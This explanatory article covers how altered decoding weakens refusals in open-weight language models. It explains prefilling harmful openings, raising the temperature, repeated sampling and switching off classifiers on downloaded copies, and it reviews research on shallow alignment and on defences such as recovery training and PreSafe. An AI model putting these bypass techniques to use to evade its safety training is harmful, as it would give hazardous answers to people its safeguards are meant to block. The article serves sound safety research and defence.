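# Altered decoding in open-weight language models: how it weakens refusals and where the risks lie

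## How a model chooses its words, and where its safeguards sit

An open-weight language model is one whose weights, the parameters learned in training, anyone can download and run. Examples include Meta's Llama models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Most developers publish the weights without the training pipeline or the datasets, though people often call these models open source. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

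Whoever runs such a model also controls decoding, the procedure that picks each next piece of text from the probabilities the model computes. Altered decoding means departing from the developer's default procedure without changing the model's weights. This matters for safety because developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and refusals are generated by the same procedure as any other text.

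### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for those two models. At every step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that every value is positive and the total is one.

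If, for example, only three tokens can follow "The soup is too", and their logits are 2 for "hot", 1 for "salty" and 0 for "cold", the softmax gives them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Decoding picks one, the software appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text, so a different word early on gives the model a different text to continue. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities at each step, each conditional on the words already there.

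Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it completes "The soup is too" with "hot" every time. On long texts, this method can go badly wrong. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the early model GPT-2 an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and generated the rest with beam search. This relative of greedy decoding keeps several candidate texts and selects the most probable overall. The output repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. They traced the loop to a feedback effect in which each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next one. GPT-2 is very weak by present standards, so the experiment is better evidence of where today's decoding methods came from than of how today's models behave.

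The alternative is to sample, which means drawing the next token at random in proportion to its probability. Temperature, written T, adjusts the odds first. The software divides every logit u by T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 2 the next word for the soup is "hot" with a probability of 51 per cent, "salty" with 31 and "cold" with 19. At T = 0.5 the figures are 87, 12 and 2. Both sets add up to 101 because of rounding. Temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

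*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives a real model's probabilities for the next word after a sentence explaining that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At T = 1, "light" has 98.3 per cent and "sunlight" 1.3 per cent, a ratio of about 76 to 1. At T = 3, they have 34.4 and 8.1 per cent, and the ratio falls to the cube root of 76, about 4 to 1. The combined share of the six most likely tokens drops from about 99.9 per cent to about 54 per cent, so the share of all other tokens rises from about 0.1 per cent to almost half.

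### Cutting off the tail

Some of this trouble occurs even without a raised temperature. As *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains, the softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so absurd continuations always keep a small probability. Holtzman and colleagues called this region the "unreliable tail". It contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together have a significant probability. If the tail holds 1 per cent of the probability at every step, the chance of drawing at least one token from it over a text of 200 tokens is about 87 per cent, and the text then continues from that mistake. Plain sampling from GPT-2 turned the unicorn story into nonsense about Bolivian cattle.

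Truncation removes improbable tokens before the draw and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to one. Three rules are common, and they differ in where they cut:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

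The table shows the results of applying them, along with greedy decoding, to the rainbow sentence and to a second text from Nguyen and colleagues, a fight scene that breaks off after "The battle that ensued". In the second text, the probability is spread more widely across the possible next words: "was" has 70.3 per cent, "lasted" 9.5, "between" 6.2 and "left" 4.5. The entries are calculated from the printed probabilities, with temperature applied before truncation.

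| Rule | Battle, T = 1 | Rainbow, T = 1 | Rainbow, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | was | light | light |
| Top-k, k = 3 | was, lasted, between | light, sunlight, water | light, sunlight, water |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | was, lasted, between, left | light | many tokens beyond the likeliest six |
| Min-p, one tenth of the top token | was, lasted | light | light, sunlight |

Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, such as three, whether the model is nearly certain or has many plausible options. Holtzman and colleagues objected to this rigidity. Top-p adapts to the model's confidence at ordinary temperatures but keeps too many tokens at high ones. Nguyen and colleagues proposed min-p to address that problem.

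Temperature and truncation also interact. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), which proposes another rule, criticises all three for their extreme sensitivity to temperature. Raising the temperature under top-k flattens the odds among the surviving tokens but leaves the list unchanged; under the other two, the list itself grows. The order of operations matters too. If the software truncates the rainbow sentence by top-p first, "light" is the only token left, and no temperature can bring back another. Two programs with the same numerical settings can therefore behave differently, so a result reported "at temperature 1.5" with little other detail may be hard to interpret.

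### Ordinary reasons to change the settings

Most reasons for changing these settings have nothing to do with refusals. Fiction is the standard example. Nguyen and colleagues describe a writer who wants many different options when naming characters and places, and who later wants the model to recall those names accurately. Someone who keeps getting the same story opening will raise the temperature, while someone who needs the same output on every run will choose greedy decoding. Beam search has to extend several candidate texts at once, which Nguyen and colleagues note slows generation noticeably, so a user may drop it just for speed.

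It is less clear how much a cleverer rule improves the writing. Nguyen and colleagues reported that human raters preferred min-p for both quality and variety. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-analysed the same data and found that the original analysis had left out a third of the scores. Only one of twelve comparisons between min-p and its rivals still favoured min-p after they corrected for the number of tests. In their own trials of nine models on school mathematics problems, they found little difference between the rules when each was tuned equally. The re-analysis is more convincing, since much of it rests on the original ratings. But users can prefer a setting without proof that it improves the prose, and popular open-source software for running models includes min-p as a standard option. A ban on unusual decoding would therefore also affect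 many fiction writers.

### Three layers of safeguard

A commercial AI service rarely relies on the model's training alone. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), companies that keep their weights private usually combine training with classifiers that check content and enforcement of the rules for users.

The innermost safeguard is the built-in refusal, which the model learned in training and produces as ordinary text. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to refuse to give illicit advice, among other things, during post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on a large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such safeguards as "baked into the model parameters".

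An external classifier is a separate model that checks prompts or answers and can block them. It plays no part in choosing tokens. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that they need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them.

In the outermost layer of safeguards, the provider monitors how people use the model. It knows which account sent each request, so it can respond to a pattern that no single answer would reveal. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the host can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anthropic used some of these measures when it banned and reported accounts that had misused its Claude models, as CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation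 and can lack oversight*.

A downloaded model comes with only the innermost layer of safeguards, the tendency to refuse that it learned in training. The weights include no second model to check the output and no record of who is asking. Tse and colleagues conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights. Casper and colleagues think this is well worth doing, but they add that anyone with access to the model can trivially switch the classifier off. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it warned that some businesses would have to add their own safeguards to match the protection built into its hosted products.

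Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to add the outer layers. A company that offers the model through its own website can filter every answer and ban abusive customers, which puts those customers in much the same position as users of a closed model. A person who runs the model at home can leave these safeguards out, and running it does not always take special equipment. According to OpenAI, the smaller gpt-oss model works on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. Tse and colleagues note that serving the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so most private individuals cannot use the most capable ones unless someone else hosts them.

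### Prompt, weights and decoding

A person in full control of a model can change its behaviour at three points: the text so far, x; the weights, θ; and the decoding rule. The model uses x and θ to compute a probability, p(next token | x; θ), for every token. The decoding rule then picks one.

Changing the prompt changes x. Jailbreaks, methods that make a model answer requests its safeguards would block, often work this way. They also threaten closed models, because any chatbot user can write a prompt. Changing the weights changes θ. The owner of a copy can train it further on new examples or edit its parameters directly, and then share the result, which is why models without refusals already circulate. Changing the decoding leaves the prompt and the weights as they were, so the model computes the same logits for the same preceding text, but the next token is chosen from them differently.

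Altered decoding requires no training data or training run. It also leaves the weights unchanged, so restoring the default settings brings back the original behaviour. Many hosted services also let customers adjust the temperature, but the provider limits the range and can still check the output.

Altered decoding does not change the model's knowledge. OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the training data for gpt-oss, and no method of picking tokens can restore facts that a model never learned, though it might produce a confident invention instead. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls the curation of training data currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. An external classifier that reads the finished text also keeps working, because it does not depend on how the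 tokens were picked. This matters a good deal on a hosted service, but it protects nobody if the person who altered the decoding has also switched the classifier off.

Changing the decoding settings does not alter the skill stored in a model's weights, but poor settings can make its answers worse. Nguyen and colleagues gave school mathematics problems to Mistral 7B, a small and now dated model. With plain sampling, it solved about 30 per cent of them at a temperature of 0.7, about 18 per cent at 1.0 and none at 1.5. Adding min-p at a temperature of 1.5 brought the score back to about 18 per cent. A user who changes the settings enough to get past a refusal may therefore also get a worse answer.

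Altered decoding changes which of the possible answers appears. The softmax gives every token some probability, so even a request that a model nearly always refuses has some compliant continuations, and a different decoding rule can produce one of them. Altered decoding does not always favour compliance. Where the refusal holds most of the probability at each step, lowering the temperature makes a refusal more likely. The danger lies with requests where a compliant answer is only slightly less likely than a refusal, and the size of that gap depends largely on the answer's first few words.

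## Why a refusal is decided in the first few words

Models tend to refuse with stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two small open-weight chat models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of cases, and the chat version of Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7 per cent.

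Qi and colleagues argue that whether a model refuses depends mostly on the first few tokens of its answer, because safety training mainly changes the model's probabilities at those positions and leaves later ones nearly unchanged. They call this shallow safety alignment. ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, named the paper one of its three Outstanding Papers.

### Comparing two models position by position

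Every chat model starts as a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not yet had the training that makes it follow instructions and refuse some of them. To find out where that training had changed the probabilities, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its own base model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

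D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) · log [ P(v) / Q(v) ]

Here P(v) is the chat model's probability for token v, Q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the chat model puts a lot of probability on tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

Suppose an answer can start with only two words, one that refuses and one that complies. If the base model gives the refusing word a probability of 20 per cent and the chat model gives it 98 per cent, the divergence between the models is about 1.5 (using natural logarithms). If, later in the answer, the base model splits its probability 50 to 50 between two words and the chat model splits it 52 to 48, the divergence is less than 0.001.

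To compare the two models on the same text, Qi and colleagues paired each of the 330 instructions with a harmful answer written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. At every position in that answer, they gave both models the instruction and the answer so far, and measured how much the models' next-token probabilities differed. For both Llama and Gemma, the difference was far larger at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts the next token much as a model with no safety training would.

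The curve alone can't show that the opening causes the refusal. Safety training is only part of what separates a chat model from its base model, and Qi and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same fading difference outside safety.

In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues began the base models' answers with the first words of a refusal and let the models continue. GPT-4 rated each result from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

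| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B, harmful answers (%) | Gemma-7B, harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

A few words of apology brought a model with no safety training almost to the level of the chat versions, which scored 0 and 2.1 per cent without them. This works because, in ordinary writing, people who begin by declining a request rarely go on to fulfil it, and the base model learned that pattern from its training text.

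Conversely, when the answer already began with harmful text, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than half. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found that all the major current open-weight models they tested remain vulnerable when a user chooses the answer's opening words.

A model can look safe in ordinary testing and still have this weakness. Suppose a harmful answer needs a complying first word, which the base model produces with probability 0.8, and the harmful remainder then follows with probability 0.9. The probability of the full harmful answer is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If training cuts the first probability to 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to 0.009, and a tester who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal. But if the complying first word does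 come up, the harmful remainder still follows with probability 0.9.

Altered decoding can cause this by changing how often an unlikely first word appears. Qi and colleagues explain earlier findings about decoding settings this way. In the published version (2025), they add that shallow alignment does not account for every known vulnerability.

### Why training stops at the opening

Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, even though developers train on complete refusals that are often hundreds of tokens long. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because people who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the model for answers it generates itself, has a similar gap. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it generates too few harmful openings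 for training to penalise what follows them.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical reason. Training raises the logit of each correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal starts with a probability of 0.05, the increase is proportional to 0.95. After "I cannot fulfill your", the base model can already predict the next words of the refusal quite well. For a token with a probability of 0.95, the increase is proportional to only 0.05, so the model learns little from the later part of the refusal.

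The proof by Lyu and colleagues assumes that the probability of the next token approaches certainty after the first positions. They checked this on two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both kinds of answer, the probability rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off. They concede that this supports only a softer version of the assumption, but argue that a probability of around 0.5 for one exact token is already high in ordinary prose. At 0.5, the push from training is still half its maximum, so the argument explains why the model learns less from later tokens but doesn't show that it learns nothing from them.

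*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the importance of the first few words to the structure of training. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive corrections from many positions, while a late token contributes only to the correction at its own position. If that were the main cause, the content of the training examples should matter less. But Qi and colleagues changed the later tokens with a small set of unusual examples, described below, which fits the other two explanations better.

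### What the model's internal state shows before it answers

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that a refusal is already determined before the model produces its first word. The researchers recorded the internal activations of seven open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families at the last token of the prompt. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from those activations whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding.

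The classifier almost perfectly separated the prompts that a model refused from those it answered, with an AUROC between 0.992 and 0.996 in all seven models. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one; guessing would give 0.5.

The figures are probably slightly too high, since Howard and colleagues used the same 500 prompts to choose which layer to read. A more serious concern is that the classifier may only recognise harmful subject matter, which would also produce a good score because half of the prompts were harmful and half were harmless. Such information is easy to find inside a model. In Qwen2.5-7B, a similar classifier distinguished ten categories of harm at the first layer, with an average AUROC of 0.903. The result from Howard and colleagues shows that the internal state contains enough information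 to predict a refusal. It doesn't prove that the refusal is decided there, although *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites earlier research linking refusals to a single direction in a model's internal state.

The wording of a refusal takes shape in the later layers. Howard and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the state at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next word, skipping the remaining layers. They applied it to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. "Sorry" was the leading prediction in none of them at layer 18 and in all of them by layer 23. They warn that this shows at which layer a particular word becomes the leading prediction, and does not locate the cause of the refusal.

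The opening words of a refusal hardly vary. Of the 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to 100 harmful prompts under greedy decoding, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". Refusals that start like an answer are very rare. Howard and colleagues found only 31 among 8,512 greedy refusals across the seven models, and most of those offered help and then refused before giving any of the requested content.

Although a refusal can be predicted before the first word, the first words still matter, as Qi and colleagues found, likely because the early signal affects the text mainly through them. Information about the request remains available at every later step, but shallow training has taught the model to use it chiefly at the start. After that, the refusal continues mainly because of the words already written, and if decoding happens to pick other words, little else brings the answer back to a refusal.

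Howard and colleagues found some evidence for this in Qwen2.5-7B. They tracked a feature (a recurring pattern in the model's internal state) associated with refusals. In samples that repeated the model's usual opening, the feature was active at 56 per cent of the first four positions, compared with 26 per cent in samples that still began as refusals but used different words. The drop is partly expected, because this feature seems to respond to refusal-style wording. Still, it suggests that even a small change in phrasing can leave the model in a state less typical of refusing.

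The opening doesn't fully determine the rest of the answer, though. Even with a harmful beginning, more than 40 per cent of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers did not receive the worst harm rating. The Llama base model still gave harmful answers to about one in six instructions when its answer began with "I cannot".

### Teaching a model to recover

One remedy is to train the model on the missing examples. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. In about half of the training cases, the text began with up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched to the refusal. In the rest, the refusal came straight away. They also included harmless requests with the model's original answers, to keep the model useful.

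The spliced text is deliberately awkward. The model doesn't expect a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer, so by Lyu and colleagues' reasoning the refusal produces a large correction. After this training, the divergence from the base model was much higher at later tokens. The table gives the share of attempts that led to a harmful answer from Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after the training.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
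|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening already in place | 42–57 | 3–5 |
| Altered decoding, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Altered decoding, a second set of instructions | 84.3 | 1.0 |
| Computer-optimised prompts, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Computer-optimised prompts, a second set of instructions | 65.6 | 19.0 |

Retraining reduced ordinary performance only slightly. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the retrained model won 49.5 per cent of the time, down from 51.8. The improvement under altered decoding is the most relevant here, because the retrained model can still refuse after the first few words. This ability is in the weights, so it remains when someone downloads the model, whereas an external classifier may not.

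The gains are uneven, however. Optimised prompts still worked almost one time in five, and altered decoding worked in 1 per cent of attempts on one test set and 11 per cent on the other. These results come from a single 2023 model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to newer ones.

Qi and colleagues found that, even after recovery training, an owner who trained the model further on harmful examples could still undo its refusals, though this succeeded less often in several cases. They tried a separate defence, a training rule that limits how far the probabilities of the first five tokens can move. After training on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 88.9 per cent of the time without the rule and 4.6 per cent with it.

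Protecting the early tokens preserved most of the refusals, which is good evidence that those tokens matter. This safeguard suits a company that lets customers train a hosted model, because the company controls the training. Someone with a downloaded copy can leave the rule out.

Lyu and colleagues doubt that protecting more of the start of a response is enough, because harmful text partway through a long refusal can still make the rest of the answer harmful. They propose training the model to return to a refusal from any point. Their first version resisted this problem better and remained competitive against several common jailbreaks, but they present it only as a starting point. *Beyond Safe Data* likewise calls genuinely deep alignment an open challenge.

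### Deciding before the reasoning starts

In reasoning models, any refusal may come well after the first few words. These models usually begin their output with a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning that can run to thousands of tokens before the answer starts.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the harmful prompts in StrongReject, a common safety test. The model failed to refuse 70.9 per cent of them when it reasoned first, compared with 3.1 per cent when reasoning was switched off. However, switching reasoning off also lowered its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 50.0 to 19.3 per cent.

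Their method, PreSafe, tries to keep the reasoning and move the safety decision in front of it. First, they collect refuse-or-answer decisions from a safer model, which can be the same model with its reasoning switched off. They train a small classifier on those decisions and use it to give each training prompt a probability of refusal, p′. Next, they attach a simple linear layer to the reasoning model. It reads the model's internal state after the prompt and before any reasoning, and produces its own estimate, p. Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

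L = L_task + λ · L_align

The first term is ordinary training on example responses, which give reasoning and an answer for harmless requests and an immediate refusal for harmful ones. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises the distance between p and p′. Its corrections pass through the linear layer into the model, so they change the internal state from which the output starts. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the classifier and the extra layer, leaving a single model with different weights that a developer could release like any other.

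They tested six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. On StrongReject, the share of harmful prompts the models failed to refuse fell from 26–67 per cent to 3–7 per cent. On the harder WildJailbreak prompts, it fell from 51–64 per cent to 14–25 per cent.

The most informative test removed the second loss term, which trains the internal state directly. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model failed to refuse 53.6 per cent of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 18.8 per cent under the full method and 64.4 per cent before any of this training. Most of the gain on these prompts therefore came from training the internal state rather than from the example refusals. This fits well with what Howard and colleagues found, and it suggests that the state before the first word can influence the refusal as well as predict it.

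The failure rates depend on which model judges the answers. For the untreated DeepSeek model on WildJailbreak, the rate was 64.4 per cent with the first judge and 79.6 per cent with a second. That gap is large, but much smaller than the improvement from PreSafe. The models trained with PreSafe still refused between 7.0 and 13.8 per cent of 500 harmless requests. Four of the six refused more of these requests than before training, while the two Qwen models refused fewer.

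Reasoning ability held up fairly well. In one comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the competition problems fell from 50.0 to 46.0 per cent, while its score on a broader mathematics test rose slightly. The remaining failures on WildJailbreak are a more serious concern, and higher temperatures make them more frequent.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains a model to write an assessment before deciding and replying. The trained model diverges from the version without this training throughout the assessment, most strongly around the token that states the decision, so the effect of the safety training is no longer concentrated in the first few words. But overwriting that decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on what replaced it. The decision is still generated text, and a user who downloads the model controls how that text is selected.

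## How temperature and repeated sampling weaken refusals

Raising the temperature makes an unlikely opening to a response more probable, and sampling again gives it another chance to appear. Huang, Gupta and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing the decoding settings alone can weaken the refusals of open-weight models. Later studies measured how often this happens, and their results depend heavily on what they count.

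### A refusal with two possible openings

Suppose a reply can start with either of two tokens, one leading to a refusal (95 per cent probability) and one leading to an answer (5 per cent). The odds are 19 to 1 in favour of refusing. Temperature T changes odds of r to 1 into r^(1/T) to 1, so at T = 2 the odds fall to √19 to 1, or about 4.4 to 1, and the refusing token's probability falls to about 81 per cent.

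Repeated sampling adds to this. If each sample has a probability p of starting with the answering token, the chance that K independent samples all refuse is (1 − p)^K, which gives:

P(at least one answer) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

| Temperature | Refusing token (%) | Answering token (%) | At least one answer in ten samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 87.7 | 12.3 | 73 |
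| 2.0 | 81.3 | 18.7 | 87 |

Firmer refusals also weaken, and by more in relative terms. If the refusing token has a probability of 99.9 per cent at T = 1, ten samples include at least one answer about 1 per cent of the time. At T = 2, this rises to 27 per cent.

Truncation can block the answer completely. With top-p set to 0.9, the refusing token reaches the 90 per cent threshold alone at T = 1, so the software drops the answering token and no number of samples will produce it. At T = 2 the refusing token has only 81 per cent, so the software keeps both tokens and the chance of an answer in ten samples is 87 per cent, the same as without truncation.

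The change between these two cases is abrupt. At a temperature of about 1.34, the refusing token's probability drops below 90 per cent, and the chance of at least one answer in ten samples jumps from zero to 65 per cent. A tester who stayed below that temperature would see only refusals. The jump doesn't occur if the software truncates before applying temperature, because truncation then removes the answering token at every temperature.

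A higher temperature can also make refusals more likely. If the answering token has a probability of 95 per cent at T = 1, the model always answers under greedy decoding but refuses about 19 per cent of the time when sampled at T = 2. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities of answering and refusing closer together, whichever was higher to begin with.

### How often the outcome changes

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from a different developer, labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

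The flip rate is the share of prompts whose label changed at least once across the 20 answers. It ranged from 18.4 per cent for Gemma 3 12B to 27.7 per cent for Qwen 3 8B and averaged 24.9 per cent.

Many of these flips were between a refusal and a hedged, partial answer. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate fell to 11.4 per cent. At least one of the 20 answers complied fully in 454 (13 per cent) of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt. The least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text.

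Higher temperatures made the outcomes less stable. The average flip rate across the five seeds at a single temperature rose from 7.8 per cent at temperature 0 to 19.4 per cent at 1.0. The effect is small but statistically very clear, as even a weak tendency would be with 3,504 cases. Larsen reports a Kendall's W of 0.038, where 0 means the prompts show no common pattern across the four temperatures and 1 means they all follow the same one. About three quarters of the cases never changed label.

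Some prompts flipped even at temperature 0, although greedy decoding should give the same answer every time. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73.4 per cent of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6 per cent. Larsen thinks the cause is probably tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

The judge also sometimes gave different labels to identical texts. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge alone.

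One of Larsen's results seems to contradict the two-token example. Full compliance was lowest, at 3.0 per cent, at the highest temperature. It is plausible, as Larsen tentatively suggests, that the models produced less coherent text at that temperature, so fewer answers properly engaged with the request.

### What happens to refusals at higher temperatures

Howard and colleagues tested temperatures from 1.0 to 2.0. They gave seven models 2,650 prompts, of which a model should refuse about half and answer the rest. Each model first responded to every prompt with greedy decoding. For each prompt a model refused (between 1,107 and 1,313 per model), the researchers then sampled ten new responses at every temperature. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each response was a refusal, and a separate check identified garbled text.

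The table shows how many of the original refusals remained. The first results column counts single samples and gives the range across models and test sets. The second counts prompts for which at least one of the ten samples was coherent and not a refusal, and gives the range across models.

| Temperature | Samples that still refuse (%) | Prompts with a coherent non-refusal in ten samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
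| 1.0 | 94.0–99.7 | 3.2–17.2 |
| 1.5 | 90.6–98.6 | 5.9–25.8 |
| 2.0 | 84.0–97.9 | 14.5–38.2 |

At a temperature of 2.0, a single sample is usually still a refusal, but a user who draws ten has a fair chance of getting at least one that isn't. But for 62 to 85 per cent of the refused prompts, none of the ten attempts produced a coherent non-refusal.

These figures are lower than the formula for repeated samples would give. In Qwen2.5-7B at T = 2.0, 6.2 per cent of the samples for refused harmful prompts were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt had the same risk, about 47 per cent of prompts would produce at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples, but the measured figure was 25 per cent. The measured figure also includes 88 harmless prompts that the model had refused, but these are too few among 1,107 to explain the gap.

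The better explanation is that the risk varies between prompts. Suppose 12 prompts in 100 fail half the time and the other 88 never fail. The average failure rate is 6 per cent, but taking ten samples per prompt will expose only the 12 weak ones. Repeated sampling mainly finds requests that the model was already close to answering and has little effect on the rest.

Real models also have many ways to refuse, which the two-token example leaves out. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-7B, 43 per cent of the samples at T = 2.0 departed from the model's usual refusal within four tokens. About half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening. Yet most samples from this model still refused in the end, as its answers to refused harmful prompts in the main test show:

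| Outcome for Qwen2.5-7B | T = 1.0 (%) | T = 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock opening | 72.5 | 47.3 |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1 | 45.2 |
| Coherent non-refusal | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Garbled or unclear | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The stock openings lost about 25 percentage points, but 22 of those went to other refusals. A refusal that starts "I would advise against" has the same effect as one that starts "I'm sorry". This is a large part of why the measured losses are so much smaller than the fall from 95 to 81 per cent in the example.

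A high temperature rarely makes a model produce harmful text in reply to a prompt it answers harmlessly under greedy decoding. Howard and colleagues also resampled such prompts at T = 2.0, and only 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of the new samples were harmful.

Chen and colleagues found a similar trend in two reasoning models they had trained with PreSafe, their method for making the refusal decision before the reasoning starts. They varied temperature, top-p and top-k separately. The models generally refused less often as each setting allowed more randomness, and temperature had the largest effect. On the WildJailbreak prompts, both models' refusal rates fell markedly once the temperature passed 0.8.

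Chen and colleagues measured PreSafe's headline results at a temperature of 0.6, below the point where failures became much more common, but anyone who downloads a PreSafe model can set a higher temperature. The failure rates in the temperature test are probably somewhat too high, though, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge. In an earlier comparison of four judge models, about 23 per cent of the answers it marked as successful attacks were not successful according to the pooled verdict of all four. This bias should affect the failure rates themselves more than their rise with temperature.

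### Why the studies disagree

The measured stability of Llama 3.1 8B depends heavily on the method of measurement. At a temperature of 1.0, it was the least stable of Larsen's four models, with 23.6 per cent of prompts changing label across five answers. But at the same temperature, it was the most stable of the seven models that Howard and colleagues tested. Only 3.2 per cent of the prompts it had refused led to a coherent non-refusal, even with ten answers per prompt.

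The difference arises partly because Larsen counted a move from refusal to partial compliance as a flip, while Howard and colleagues distinguished only refusals from non-refusals. Larsen's prompts also included many requests for copyrighted text, which drew the least consistent responses.

The choice of prompts also affects whether sampling can appear to raise or lower refusals. Howard and colleagues started from prompts that models refused under greedy decoding, so sampling could only reduce the number of refusals. Larsen's compliance rate covers all the harmful prompts, so changes from refusal to compliance are partly offset by changes from compliance to refusal.

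Howard and colleagues also report results for all the prompts that a model should refuse, and the losses there are smaller. Between greedy decoding and sampling at T = 2.0, the share of these prompts refused fell by at most 9.6 percentage points, and for one model on one test set it rose by 1.6 points. The largest fall was for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak, where up to 7 per cent of the output was garbled and counted as a failure to refuse. The average effect of temperature is therefore modest, which makes Larsen's results less surprising.

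The studies also differ in truncation. Larsen switched it off, so improbable tokens remained available at every step. Howard and colleagues used each developer's default truncation for six of their models. For Llama, they used a different truncation rule because, in a trial run with the default, their check flagged 70.5 per cent of answers as garbled at T = 1.5 and nearly all of them at T = 2.0.

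Truncation therefore has two opposite effects on safety. It can protect a refusal by removing the answering token, as in the two-token example. But if that token remains, truncation keeps the rest of the answer readable. Without truncation, a very high temperature may get past the refusal but also make the answer unreadable. A study that reports only the temperature leaves out much of what determines the result.

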